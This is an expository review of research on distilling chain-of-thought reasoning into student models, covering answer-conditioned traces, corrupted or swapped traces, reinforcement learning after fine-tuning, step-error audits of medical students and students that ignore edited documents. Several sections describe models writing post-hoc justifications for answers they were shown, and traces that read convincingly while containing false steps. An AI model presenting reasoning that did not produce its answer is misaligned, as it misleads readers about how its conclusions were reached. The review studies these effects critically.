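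The answer-conditioned student still tends to state its answer early when it isn't given one. On MATH-500, it stated its own final answer in the first fifth of the chain 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the answer-blind student. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the rates were 45.2% and 35.8%. Part of this gap arises because the answer-conditioned student writes longer chains, so the same sentence falls earlier as a fraction of the whole. Within a fixed number of characters, the gap on solved problems shrinks to between 2 and 4 points. Reasoning that comes after an answer can check or revise it, but can't have led the student to state it in the first place.

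The answer-conditioned student's longer chains are odd, since it trained on shorter ones. It also failed to give a usable answer within the 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Lee and colleagues think it never learned to search for an unknown answer and so keeps writing without settling on one. These failures explain only part of the drop in accuracy, because on problems where both students gave an answer, the answer-conditioned one was still 7 to 10 points less accurate, depending on the run.

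### Seeing the answer or being asked to justify it

The harmful prompt reveals the answer and asks for reasoning that reaches it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer visible and changing the instruction.

| Prompt | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, with a request for reasoning that reaches it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7 |
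| Answer shown, neutral "final-check" instruction | 93.7 |
| Answer shown, neutral "out-of-band" instruction | 94.3 |
| Answer not shown | 95.1 |

The "derive first" instruction recovers 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points, a little more than the paper's "about two-thirds", and the neutral instructions recover over 90%. So for a short final answer, the request to justify it matters far more than seeing it. The remaining loss may be slightly larger than the table shows, because the neutral students used a modified training setup in which an answer-blind student scored 96.2 in its one run. That would put the loss from seeing the answer at around 2 points.

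The amount of information on show matters too. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a model a complete worked solution, including its chain of thought, and simply asked it to solve the question correctly. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 correct responses of this kind, and its MATH-500 score fell from 92.2 to 65.5. With 800 unguided responses it scored 90.9. (The starting score is far above the 79.6 that Lee and colleagues measured for the same model, so the improvement they report for it probably depends on their test settings.)

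The guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the unguided ones. In a sample of 100 problems, guided responses used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 9 times per response, compared with 183 times for unguided ones. Kim and colleagues blame the loss of these expressions of doubt, which often come just before a model corrects itself. They didn't train a student on unguided responses of the same length, so the shorter length may be partly responsible. When they showed the model only the final write-up, without the chain of thought, its responses stayed long and used such words 160 times. A neutral instruction may therefore be enough when the model sees a short answer, but not when it has a full solution to copy.

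Even a writer who sees the full solution can produce good training data if something keeps its reasoning within the student's reach. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a 7B teacher to explain known solutions, with the reward

r = r(solution) − λ · r(gap).

The first term is higher when the explanation makes the correct solution more probable to a student model. The second measures how far the next-token probabilities of the teacher, which is given the solution, are from those of the student, which is given only the question and the explanation so far. This amounts to directly penalizing the distance between P(c | q, a) and P(c | q). Both terms also include the worst token, so one unexplained leap brings a large penalty even in a long explanation.

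A 7B student trained on this teacher's explanations of 17,000 problems averaged 49.5 on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. A student trained on much larger models' edited traces for the same number of problems averaged 46.6. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result, because the student averaged 39.2 before this training and had plenty of room to improve. Cetin and colleagues also didn't compare their teacher with an answer-blind one of the same size.

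### Repairing the student's own attempt

Another way to limit the damage is to use the answer only after the model has tried and failed. HEAL keeps the teacher's failed attempt up to a point in its first third, just before the largest jump in the teacher's uncertainty about its next words. It then gives the teacher a hint and has it continue from there. To remove reasoning such as "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36", a filter checks for steps that are surprising in themselves but suddenly make the answer near-certain, and discards the most suspicious fifth of the traces.

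REDIST, a method from October 2026, starts from the student's attempts instead. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to questions that come with a set of passages, only some of them relevant. The student writes four drafts and the system selects one. If the selected draft's answer is right, a larger model tidies the reasoning without receiving the correct answer separately. If the draft's answer is wrong, the larger model also receives the correct answer, with a warning to treat it as "a checking hint, not evidence" and not to invent facts to justify it.

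Rules then remove any rewritten trace that openly states the answer. Of the remaining candidates, the system keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable for a frozen copy of the student, provided the copy also gives that answer. The system found an acceptable repair for 1,004 of the 1,625 failed drafts. The other 621 questions stayed in the training set with an answer but no reasoning.

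The table gives the percentage of exact answers from Qwen3-8B students trained only on MuSiQue questions. The other two tests measure how well the training carries over.

| Training data | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus STaR-style hinted traces | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
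| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |
| REDIST without repairs | 57.7 | 62.6 | 57.6 |
| REDIST, with the rewriter not shown the draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |

Traces written with the answer in view seem to help here, even the plain STaR-style ones, some of which openly refer to the supplied answer. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues tried a similar rescue of failed problems with Qwen3-8B, and it lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2. But the hinted traces here also increased the number of training questions from 1,466 to 3,671. A student that answers 34% of the questions may gain more from the extra problems than it loses by picking up flaws in the traces, whereas one that already solves 95% of a test has little to gain from them.

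The benefit of the repairs is also uncertain. In the version without repairs, the student trained on its failed drafts followed by the correct answer, so the reasoning often supported a different answer from the one given. Questions with an accepted repair in the full method appeared four times each in both versions. The version without repairs is a weak baseline, and outperforming it doesn't show how the repairs compare with sound reasoning written without seeing the answer.

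REDIST also avoids much of what caused the harm in mathematics. Its filter removes the kind of sentence that Lee and colleagues deleted by hand, and the rewriter can check the answer against the passages. The wording of its prompt is less clearly safe. It presents the answer as a hint for checking, but it also includes the instruction to "derive the supplied target from the evidence", which is somewhere between "derive first" and the harmful request.

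The last row of the table may be the most informative, because the rewriter has the same access to the answer as in the full method but lacks the student's draft. Removing the draft lowered the 2WikiMultiHopQA score by 20 points, far more than the uncertainty of about 3 points either way on each score. Starting from the student's own reasoning probably keeps the trace closer to what the student could write alone, which the reward used by Cetin and colleagues also encourages.

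So the two results are compatible, but Li and colleagues haven't shown that their repairs avoid the penalty. To test this directly, researchers could give the rewriter the same failed drafts and passages and tell it that each draft is wrong, but withhold the answer. They could then train one student on each version's repairs, using only the questions that both versions repaired. The students would differ only in whether the rewriter had seen the answer.

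## Which parts of a trace improve the student's answers

Every chain in Lee and colleagues' two sets ended in a right answer, but one set was much worse to learn from, so a right answer is not enough to make a trace good training data. It is less clear whether the reasoning before the answer has to be right. A student might benefit instead from the trace's layout, from the extra tokens the student writes before answering, from a few key words, or from text that resembles what the student would write anyway. Researchers try to separate these explanations by damaging one feature of the traces and leaving the others alone.

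### Shuffled rationales

*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) was an early attempt to find which parts of a trace improve the student's answers. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given multiple-choice questions with the correct answers and wrote an answer-conditioned rationale for each. The students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

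| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6 |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 |

For all three students on all three datasets, rationales helped more when they came after the answer than before it, and shuffling their words made the students' answers much worse only when the rationales came first.

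A student that answers before giving its rationale never has to write the rationale at inference time, as with Hsieh and colleagues' students. When the shuffled rationale comes first, the student has to write jumbled words before it can answer.

Most of each rationale was also unnecessary. Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the words that most influenced the answer, and GPT-2 scored 71.3 with those words placed after the answer. Meaningless filler tokens before the answer also raised accuracy, but never as much as real rationales did, so extra computation explains only part of the gain.

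### False traces with right answers

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted traces that read normally but were false. They used questions that come with a passage and split each question into two steps by rule. The classification step gives the type of question, and the retrieval step quotes the fact that answers it. A program fills in both steps from the dataset's labels, so checking a trace doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

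For example, one question asks where a man worked while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the relation as "during" and quotes his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. An incorrect trace might give the relation as "overlap" and quote a job from 1959. Both training examples end with the right answer, the museum.

The questions came from three datasets. CoTemp QA asks about events that coincide in time, MARCO contains real queries to the Bing search engine, and bAbI tests simple deduction from short statements. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of the classification and retrieval steps, in that order, in the students' own traces.

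| Dataset and student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Steps, after correct traces | Steps, after incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 47.1 / 79.0 | 20.4 / 56.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 | 39.1 / 79.4 | 18.8 / 73.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 60.0 / 81.2 | 21.6 / 75.5 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 60.4 / 40.6 | 6.9 / 52.5 |
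| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 | 59.9 / 21.4 | 20.0 / 43.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 | 60.6 / 24.7 | 17.8 / 0 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 61.7 / 24.7 | 3.5 / 0 |

Training on correct traces always made students better at classifying questions, but it didn't reliably improve their answers. On CoTemp, both small students did best after training on false traces. Correct traces worked best on MARCO, and training on answers alone worked best on bAbI.

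However, correct traces clearly beat answers alone in only one of the seven rows. If correct traces don't help on a task, making them false can't remove much benefit, so most of these comparisons are a poor test of why traces help when they do.

The retrieval scores are also strange, because students trained to quote wrong facts still scored up to 75% on quoting the right one, and on MARCO they beat the students trained on correct traces. Either the scoring was lenient or some of the "incorrect" traces contained the right fact.

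The abstract reports that "correct traces led to correct solutions only for 28% test-set problems". Taken literally, this is the share of all test problems on which both the trace and the answer were right, not the chance that a correct trace leads to a correct answer. The results section gives 2.5% on MARCO and 22.6% on bAbI as examples of the same measure, but doesn't explain which students and datasets the 28% covers.

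A low count can simply mean that few traces were right. The chance of a right answer after a correct trace is more informative, and Bhambri and colleagues give figures from which we can work it out. (They don't say outright that these are shares of the correct traces, but no other reading fits their accuracy scores.)

| Dataset and student | Right answers overall | Right answers after a correct trace |
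|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 52.9% | 57.2% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 39.6% | 48.2% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 26.3% | 6.9% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.7% | 5.2% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 94.4% | 95.5% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% | 94.5% |

A correct trace made a right answer somewhat more likely on CoTemp and hardly more likely on bAbI. On MARCO, it made a right answer much less likely. This is so odd that I would suspect the scoring of the answers before drawing any conclusion about reasoning.

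### What readers could follow

Bhambri and colleagues also trained students on three other kinds of CoTemp trace: DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of that reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini's explanations of it. R1's reasoning gave the best accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-built correct traces gave the worst.

They then recruited 100 people in four groups of 25. Each group read five examples of one kind of trace and rated them from 1 to 5.

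| Rating | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Agreed with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

R1's reasoning was the most useful text for training but the hardest to read, averaging 3.39 on the six questions about readability and 4.59 on the three about effort. Length probably explains much of the difficulty, since R1 wrote long paragraphs and the rule-built traces were two sentences long.

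Two of the survey questions are labelled "faithfulness", but they cover gaps in the reasoning and agreement with the passage. Readers could not tell whether a trace had led to the answer. The score of 4.86 for helping people understand the model's conclusion shows that readers found the explanation convincing, which is a reason for caution if the explanation might be wrong.

### Traces from the wrong maze

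Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a task in which a program can check every step. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from a standard search algorithm called A*. For each cell n, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell four steps from the start, with the goal two columns and three rows away, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. A* always explores the available cell with the lowest f next. The trace lists these operations in order, and a checker replays them to find any illegal step.

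In the "swapped" training set, each maze has the trace from a different maze but keeps its own correct path as the answer. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Random walls | Same kind | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Random walls | Caves | 62.1 | 95.4 |

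A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of the loop-free mazes. Adding traces to the training data greatly improved this result, even when each trace described a different maze. The models trained on these swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for a maze they solved.

The maze results are stronger evidence than the question-answering results, because the traces clearly improved accuracy on mazes. The benefit may come from the extra computation that a long trace allows, or from what the student learns from the traces about mazes in general.

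Consistency among the training traces also seems to matter. As Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a larger share of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. A model trained only on swapped traces may learn to ignore them and find the path from the maze itself, while a model trained on a mixture can't distinguish which traces to use.

Reinforcement learning made the models more accurate without making their reasoning more valid. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

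These small models had never learned ordinary language, so the result may not carry over to distilled language models. However, the researchers report largely consistent results from fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the same task.

### Chains that end in a wrong answer

Most pipelines discard traces with wrong answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained students on these traces instead. Gemma-2-27B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the researchers sorted these by final answer. They left the wrong answers in the training text. The table gives each student's best accuracy during training.

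| Student and test | Human-written solutions | Chains with right answers | Chains with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH-500 | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | None available | 36 | 16 |

In Countdown, where the student has to combine given numbers to reach an exact target, training on chains with right answers worked far better than training on chains with wrong ones. On GSM8K, the two kinds worked about equally well.

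A chain with a wrong answer can still contain plenty of sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's chains with wrong answers and ten with right answers. They found only minor problems in six of the chains with wrong answers, and fundamental flaws in four of those with right answers. The sample is small, but it suggests that filtering by final answer is a rough way to select good reasoning.

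They also argue that model-written chains work better because they are closer to what the student would write. On MATH problems, the student's initial loss was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on Gemma's. Having Gemma paraphrase the human solutions raised a 9B student's MATH-500 score from 30 to 37, above the 34 it reached with Gemma's own chains that reached the right answer. But the paraphrases lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, so something else about the rewording may have helped.

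Closeness can't explain everything. The researchers also asked Gemma for completely flawed chains, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its chains that reached the right answer. As the flawed share rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the 2B student's accuracy fell from 23 to 18, 14, 12 and 8%, even though the initial loss hardly changed.

The most useful comparison is between students trained on the completely flawed chains, which scored 8%, and those trained on ordinary chains with wrong answers, which scored 19%. Both sets of chains end in wrong answers and are about equally close to the student's own writing, so the 11-point difference is good evidence that sound steps improve the student's answers.

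Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025), in *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, found a much larger benefit from right traces. Their method, ReGiFT, trains models on a larger model's reasoning about reading-comprehension questions. They tested the students on BBQ, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a passage doesn't support them. These are Llama-3.1-8B's scores on the nationality questions:

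| Training traces | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.1 |
| Traces with right answers | 86.5 |
| All traces | 69.8 |
| Traces with wrong answers | 14.4 |

Kabra and colleagues take this as strong evidence that correct reasoning matters. But the student given wrong traces was also trained on the wrong answers that came with them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. Their main experiment is more helpful, because training on the dataset's correct answers alone gave 70.1, compared with 89.5 for the full method. Traces with right answers clearly helped, but this doesn't show that they helped because their reasoning was correct.

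### What reinforcement learning removes

The most systematic study of corrupted traces separates wrong reasoning from wrong answers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of GSM8K. They inserted six kinds of error they had seen models make into the first or last equation of 10% to 100% of the traces. In the share example, a calculation error might turn 300 ÷ 20 into 12, and a program would carry the 12 forward to reach $1,560.

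With fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.6% when the training data was clean and averaged 13.8% when every example was corrupt. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded. Accuracy fell most when right traces were followed by wrong answers, and least when wrong traces were followed by right answers. Errors in the first equation hurt more than errors in the last, presumably because they affect more of the steps.

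Reinforcement learning then removed almost all of the difference. With GRPO, students trained on clean data reached 60.7%, and the average for those trained on corrupted data was always within half a point of that. The worst version ended 1.8 points lower.

Training did not have to start from good reasoning either. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eight short addition problems, all with wrong sums, and it reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning alone. They conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and finds reasoning that works during reinforcement learning.

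Part of this gap is probably due to formatting, because the scorer accepts answers only in an exact format. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, reinforcement learning alone reached 80.1%. The scores also cover only final answers, so testing the title's claim that models "unlearn" corrupted reasoning would require checking the reasoning steps, especially since the maze models became more accurate without writing valid traces.

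Pipelines such as Chain-of-Agents add reinforcement learning after distillation, so their final scores are weak evidence about the quality of the traces. Much worse traces might have led to a similar score.

### Why the results disagree

The kind of corruption probably matters most. A student trained on false traces followed by right answers can learn to write the trace and then ignore it. Wrong answers are harder to ignore because the test measures answers. Errors carried through a calculation also teach the student to rely on bad steps, whereas a trace from another maze doesn't, because it has no connection to the answer.

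The effect of a trace also depends on the task. Many CoTemp and bAbI answers can be copied from the passage, and students did well on bAbI without any trace. In GSM8K and Countdown, a small student usually needs the result of one step to work out the next. The maze results don't fit this explanation neatly, since models trained on paths alone did badly and irrelevant traces still helped. The maze models had 500,000 examples of a single task, which may have been enough to learn another way of finding the path.

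There is less evidence about the effect of student size. On CoTemp, false traces were best for both small students and worst for the 8B one, but the 8B student answered only about 26 fewer of the 950 questions correctly than it did with correct traces. Size can't be the whole explanation, because corrupted arithmetic badly hurt a 1B model.

### Tracing sentences to the teacher

Another approach is to look at what a distilled student writes on new problems. In December 2025, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compared how likely three models were to write each sentence: the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. For a sentence of K tokens, each model's score is

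p = exp[ (1/K) Σₖ log pₖ ],

where pₖ is the probability it gives to token k after reading everything before it. This is a geometric mean, so long sentences don't score lower just for being long.

Two thresholds, α and β, turn these scores into labels. If all three scores are within α of each other, the sentence is "shared". Otherwise, it is a "teacher" sentence if the teacher's score exceeds the original student's by more than β, and a "student" sentence if the reverse is true. The rest are "boosted", meaning that the teacher and original student score about the same but the distilled student's score has changed, usually upwards. Here are four invented examples with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1:

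| Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 | Shared |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 | Teacher |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Student |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Boosted |

In three open distilled models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up over 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start, where the models analyse the question and plan. In the two smaller models, teacher sentences were also more common in correct responses, while boosted sentences were more common in incorrect ones.

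So students carry over some of the teacher's habits to new problems. But the labels measure only how likely each model was to write a sentence, so "Let me restate the problem" could be labeled a teacher sentence even if it contributes nothing to the answer.

Liu and colleagues also used the method to choose training data, picking the response with the most teacher sentences from several by the same teacher. Across four main combinations of teacher, student and dataset, this raised average mathematics scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. It also beat choosing the response closest to the student's own writing.

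This result seems to contradict Chandra and colleagues, but they compared a model's writing with people's, whereas all the responses here came from one model. A student may need a familiar style and still learn most from steps it wouldn't have produced itself. Length could also explain the result. In one setting, choosing the longest response scored 57.9, compared with 58.7 for choosing the one with the most teacher sentences and 56.2 for choosing at random.

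The method is harder to apply to a pipeline, because a team of agents with tools doesn't have a single probability for each sentence. Scoring sentences with the model behind the agents would leave out the search results, the critic's objections and the harness.

### What accuracy can show about a pipeline

Higher accuracy after pipeline distillation does not show that the student learned the pipeline's reasoning. Suppose a student trains on many records like the one in which a critic catches the mistake about the 12 shares. It might learn to check its divisions, or it might learn only that solutions have several steps and often contain the word "Wait". In the second case, it could still become more accurate because it writes more before answering.

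It would take fairly little extra work to train a second student as a control, using the same questions and answers but replacing each trace with one from a different question. If both students did equally well, the gain couldn't depend on reasoning about the particular question. The pipeline comparisons described earlier don't include this control.

Students that can still use tools are a partial exception. When Kang and colleagues' small agents search for a fact and then use it, we can see from the log that they have learned to search, even if the thoughts around the search contribute nothing.

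## Step errors and ignored evidence after distillation

A student can answer more questions correctly after distillation while its written reasoning becomes less dependable. One team found this by checking whether each step was true, and another by changing the documents the student had to answer from, which measures its use of evidence. Neither method directly tests faithfulness.

### More right answers, more false steps

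Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chains of thought that DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They kept only chains that reached the right answer. On 1,273 test questions, training raised the model's accuracy from 72.9% to 76.3% when it answered each question once, and from 74.7% to 84.4% when the most common of 64 answers counted. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.096 to 0.034.

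They then took one chain per question from each model, split it into steps, and had another model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. They gave the judge the question, the options and the correct answer, but not the rest of the chain, so the chain's overall persuasiveness couldn't affect its labels. They told it to ignore tone and label each step correct, wrong or uncertain. The error rate leaves out the uncertain steps.

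| Model | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Uncertain steps | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Student of DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
| Student of a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B | 4,749 | 3,312 | 809 | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 itself | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

After distillation, the student wrote shorter chains with more false steps, about 3.2 per chain compared with 2.4 before. Correct steps fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per chain. Unlike students trained on deliberately incorrect traces, this one learned from a teacher whose steps were mostly right, so it can't simply have copied the errors.

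Filtering by final answer would not remove the problem. On the 784 questions where both versions of the student chose the right option, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

The voted accuracy could rise this much because small shifts in the votes often change the winner. For example, if a wrong option leads the right one by 30 votes to 26 out of 64, moving three votes from the wrong option to the right one makes the right one win by 29 to 27. In the experiment, the right option had already been in second place on 123 of the 159 questions where training corrected the vote. The student only had to become slightly better at picking the right option, which it can do without learning every fact in a clinical explanation.

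One possible reason for the errors is that skills and facts can transfer separately. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, using random lookup tables as "facts" and calculations that combine them as "skills". Students trained with the reverse measure of the gap between student and teacher scored 79.1% on new kinds of combination but only 13.1% on single facts that the teacher knew and they didn't. A medical student model may similarly learn to write like a clinician without learning the medicine. However, the medical student here learned by supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to the forward measure, and the forward measure transferred facts much better in Tang and Yang's experiments. Their result therefore doesn't directly explain the medical errors.

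### Checking the judge

The language model that labeled 50% of the steps false could be wrong, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other judges and other ways of presenting the text, mostly on the first 500 questions.

| Check | Error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Judge not shown the correct answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% |
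| Text split into sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| GLM-4-32B as the judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B as the judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinician, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% |

The style swap tested whether the judge was reacting to format, because the original student often wrote numbered outlines and the distilled one wrote smooth prose. Kimi rewrote each model's steps in the other's style, and the gap remained.

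The absolute rates vary too much for any of them to be a reliable estimate of how many steps are false. The increase is more convincing because it appears in every row, though some rows are weak evidence for it. GLM and Hunyuan gave no verdict on most steps, and if all of those steps were correct, their increases would shrink to 1.6 and 0.25 points.

The clinician, who did not know which model had written each step, found errors in 2.4% of the teacher's steps. The 150 reviewed steps included only about 50 from each of the three models, so the 13-point difference between the two versions of the student could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues also weighted the results to match the proportions in the AI judge's labels, so the clinician's figures are not fully independent of the judge's. Mainly, the clinician confirmed that many of the flagged steps contain real medical mistakes.

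In the main audit, the error rate for steps that propose or compare diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%, more than for any other kind of step. This finding is less secure, because when the judge couldn't see the correct answer, the rate rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, which could have been due to chance. Some of the rise in the main audit may have come from the judge marking reasonable diagnoses as false because they weren't the correct one.

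After distillation, far more of the student's steps were wrong, but it used cautious words such as "might" and "probably" about as often as before, so readers would have trouble noticing the change. Steps with these words were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than steps without them, both before and after training.

### Where the pattern stops

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students and subjects.

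| Student and test | Accuracy before → after | Step errors before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedMCQA | 59.6 → 59.4 | 32.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedBullets5 (clinical cases) | 53.4 → 57.4 | 65.5 → 78.4 |
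| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4 → 92.6 | 6.7 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.6 → 94.6 | 9.2 → 8.6 |

Mistral-7B, the weakest student, improved on both measures. Jiang and colleagues think it lacked so much medical knowledge that almost anything it learned from the teacher helped. However, the judge marked 14.9% of its steps as uncertain after training and almost none before. If all of those steps were errors, the error rate would be about 57% both before and after training, so it is safer to conclude only that Mistral's steps didn't clearly get worse.

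On GSM8K, step errors rose after distillation, though accuracy hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues don't count this as a repeat of the medical result, partly because the teacher's error rate (8.8%) was higher than the untrained student's. But the distilled student had a higher error rate than both, so training on a teacher's traces can add false steps outside medicine too. ARC-Challenge is the clearest case where step errors did not increase.

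They attribute the difference to how tightly the answer constrains the reasoning. A wrong sum usually spoils the answer to a school mathematics problem, so keeping only traces with correct answers removes many bad steps. But a medical explanation can make a false claim about a disease it rules out and still reach the correct multiple-choice answer. This account is plausible, but the comparison covers too few subjects to confirm it.

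### Had the student already chosen its answer?

The distilled student's steps may have been unreliable because it picked an option first and then wrote a justification. To test this, Jiang and colleagues cut off each chain at successive points, including before its first step, and appended "The answer is (". They then measured the probability of the option the student eventually gave, whether or not it was right.

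| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Lowest probability partway through | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Average step at which the choice settled | 1.35 | 1.69 |

So distillation made the student's answer less settled before the reasoning began and more likely to change during it. This is good evidence that training did not teach the student to choose an answer first and justify it afterwards.

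A change in the student's confidence along a trace isn't evidence that it relies on its steps, since confidence can change for reasons other than the content of the steps. The student often leaned towards its eventual answer before writing anything, though less strongly than before training. Its probability of 0.64 was still well above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

### Answers that ignore the document

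The medical student model had to supply its facts from memory. A student model can still answer from memory when the facts are in the prompt, and ordinary tests won't reveal this because the document in the prompt often matches what the model remembers.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used QASPER, a dataset of questions about research papers on language processing. For each question, they changed one fact in the paper that determines the answer, along with any passages that depend on it, and left everything else alone. In the share example, this would be like changing the 2015 price on a web page from $20 to $30. The right answer based on that page would change from $1,950 to $1,300, and a student that still answered $1,950 would be ignoring the page.

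They report two measures:

- *Counterfactual accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly from the edited document.
- *Bypass* is how often the model repeats the old answer after the edit, counting only questions it first answered correctly from the original document.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| Answer from the original document | Questions | New correct answer after the edit | Old answer after the edit | Some other answer |
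|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 36 | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | 50 | 8 | 2 | 40 |

Counterfactual accuracy is (36 + 8)/100 = 44%. Bypass is 10/50 = 20%, because the two old answers in the bottom row don't count.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher for methods that needed one. The chain-of-thought method used only traces with correct answers, and on-policy distillation used the reverse measure. Each model's bypass rate covers a different set of questions, so the last column multiplies it by original accuracy to give a share of all questions.

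| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass | Old answer kept, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 9.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 11.9% |
| Chain-of-thought fine-tuning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 15.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 18.8% |

Methods that did better on the original documents did worse on the edited ones. On-policy distillation gained 3.4 points on the originals and lost 5.3 on the edited documents. The student also kept its old answer on nearly twice as many questions as before training, so the change in which questions are counted doesn't fully explain the rise in bypass.

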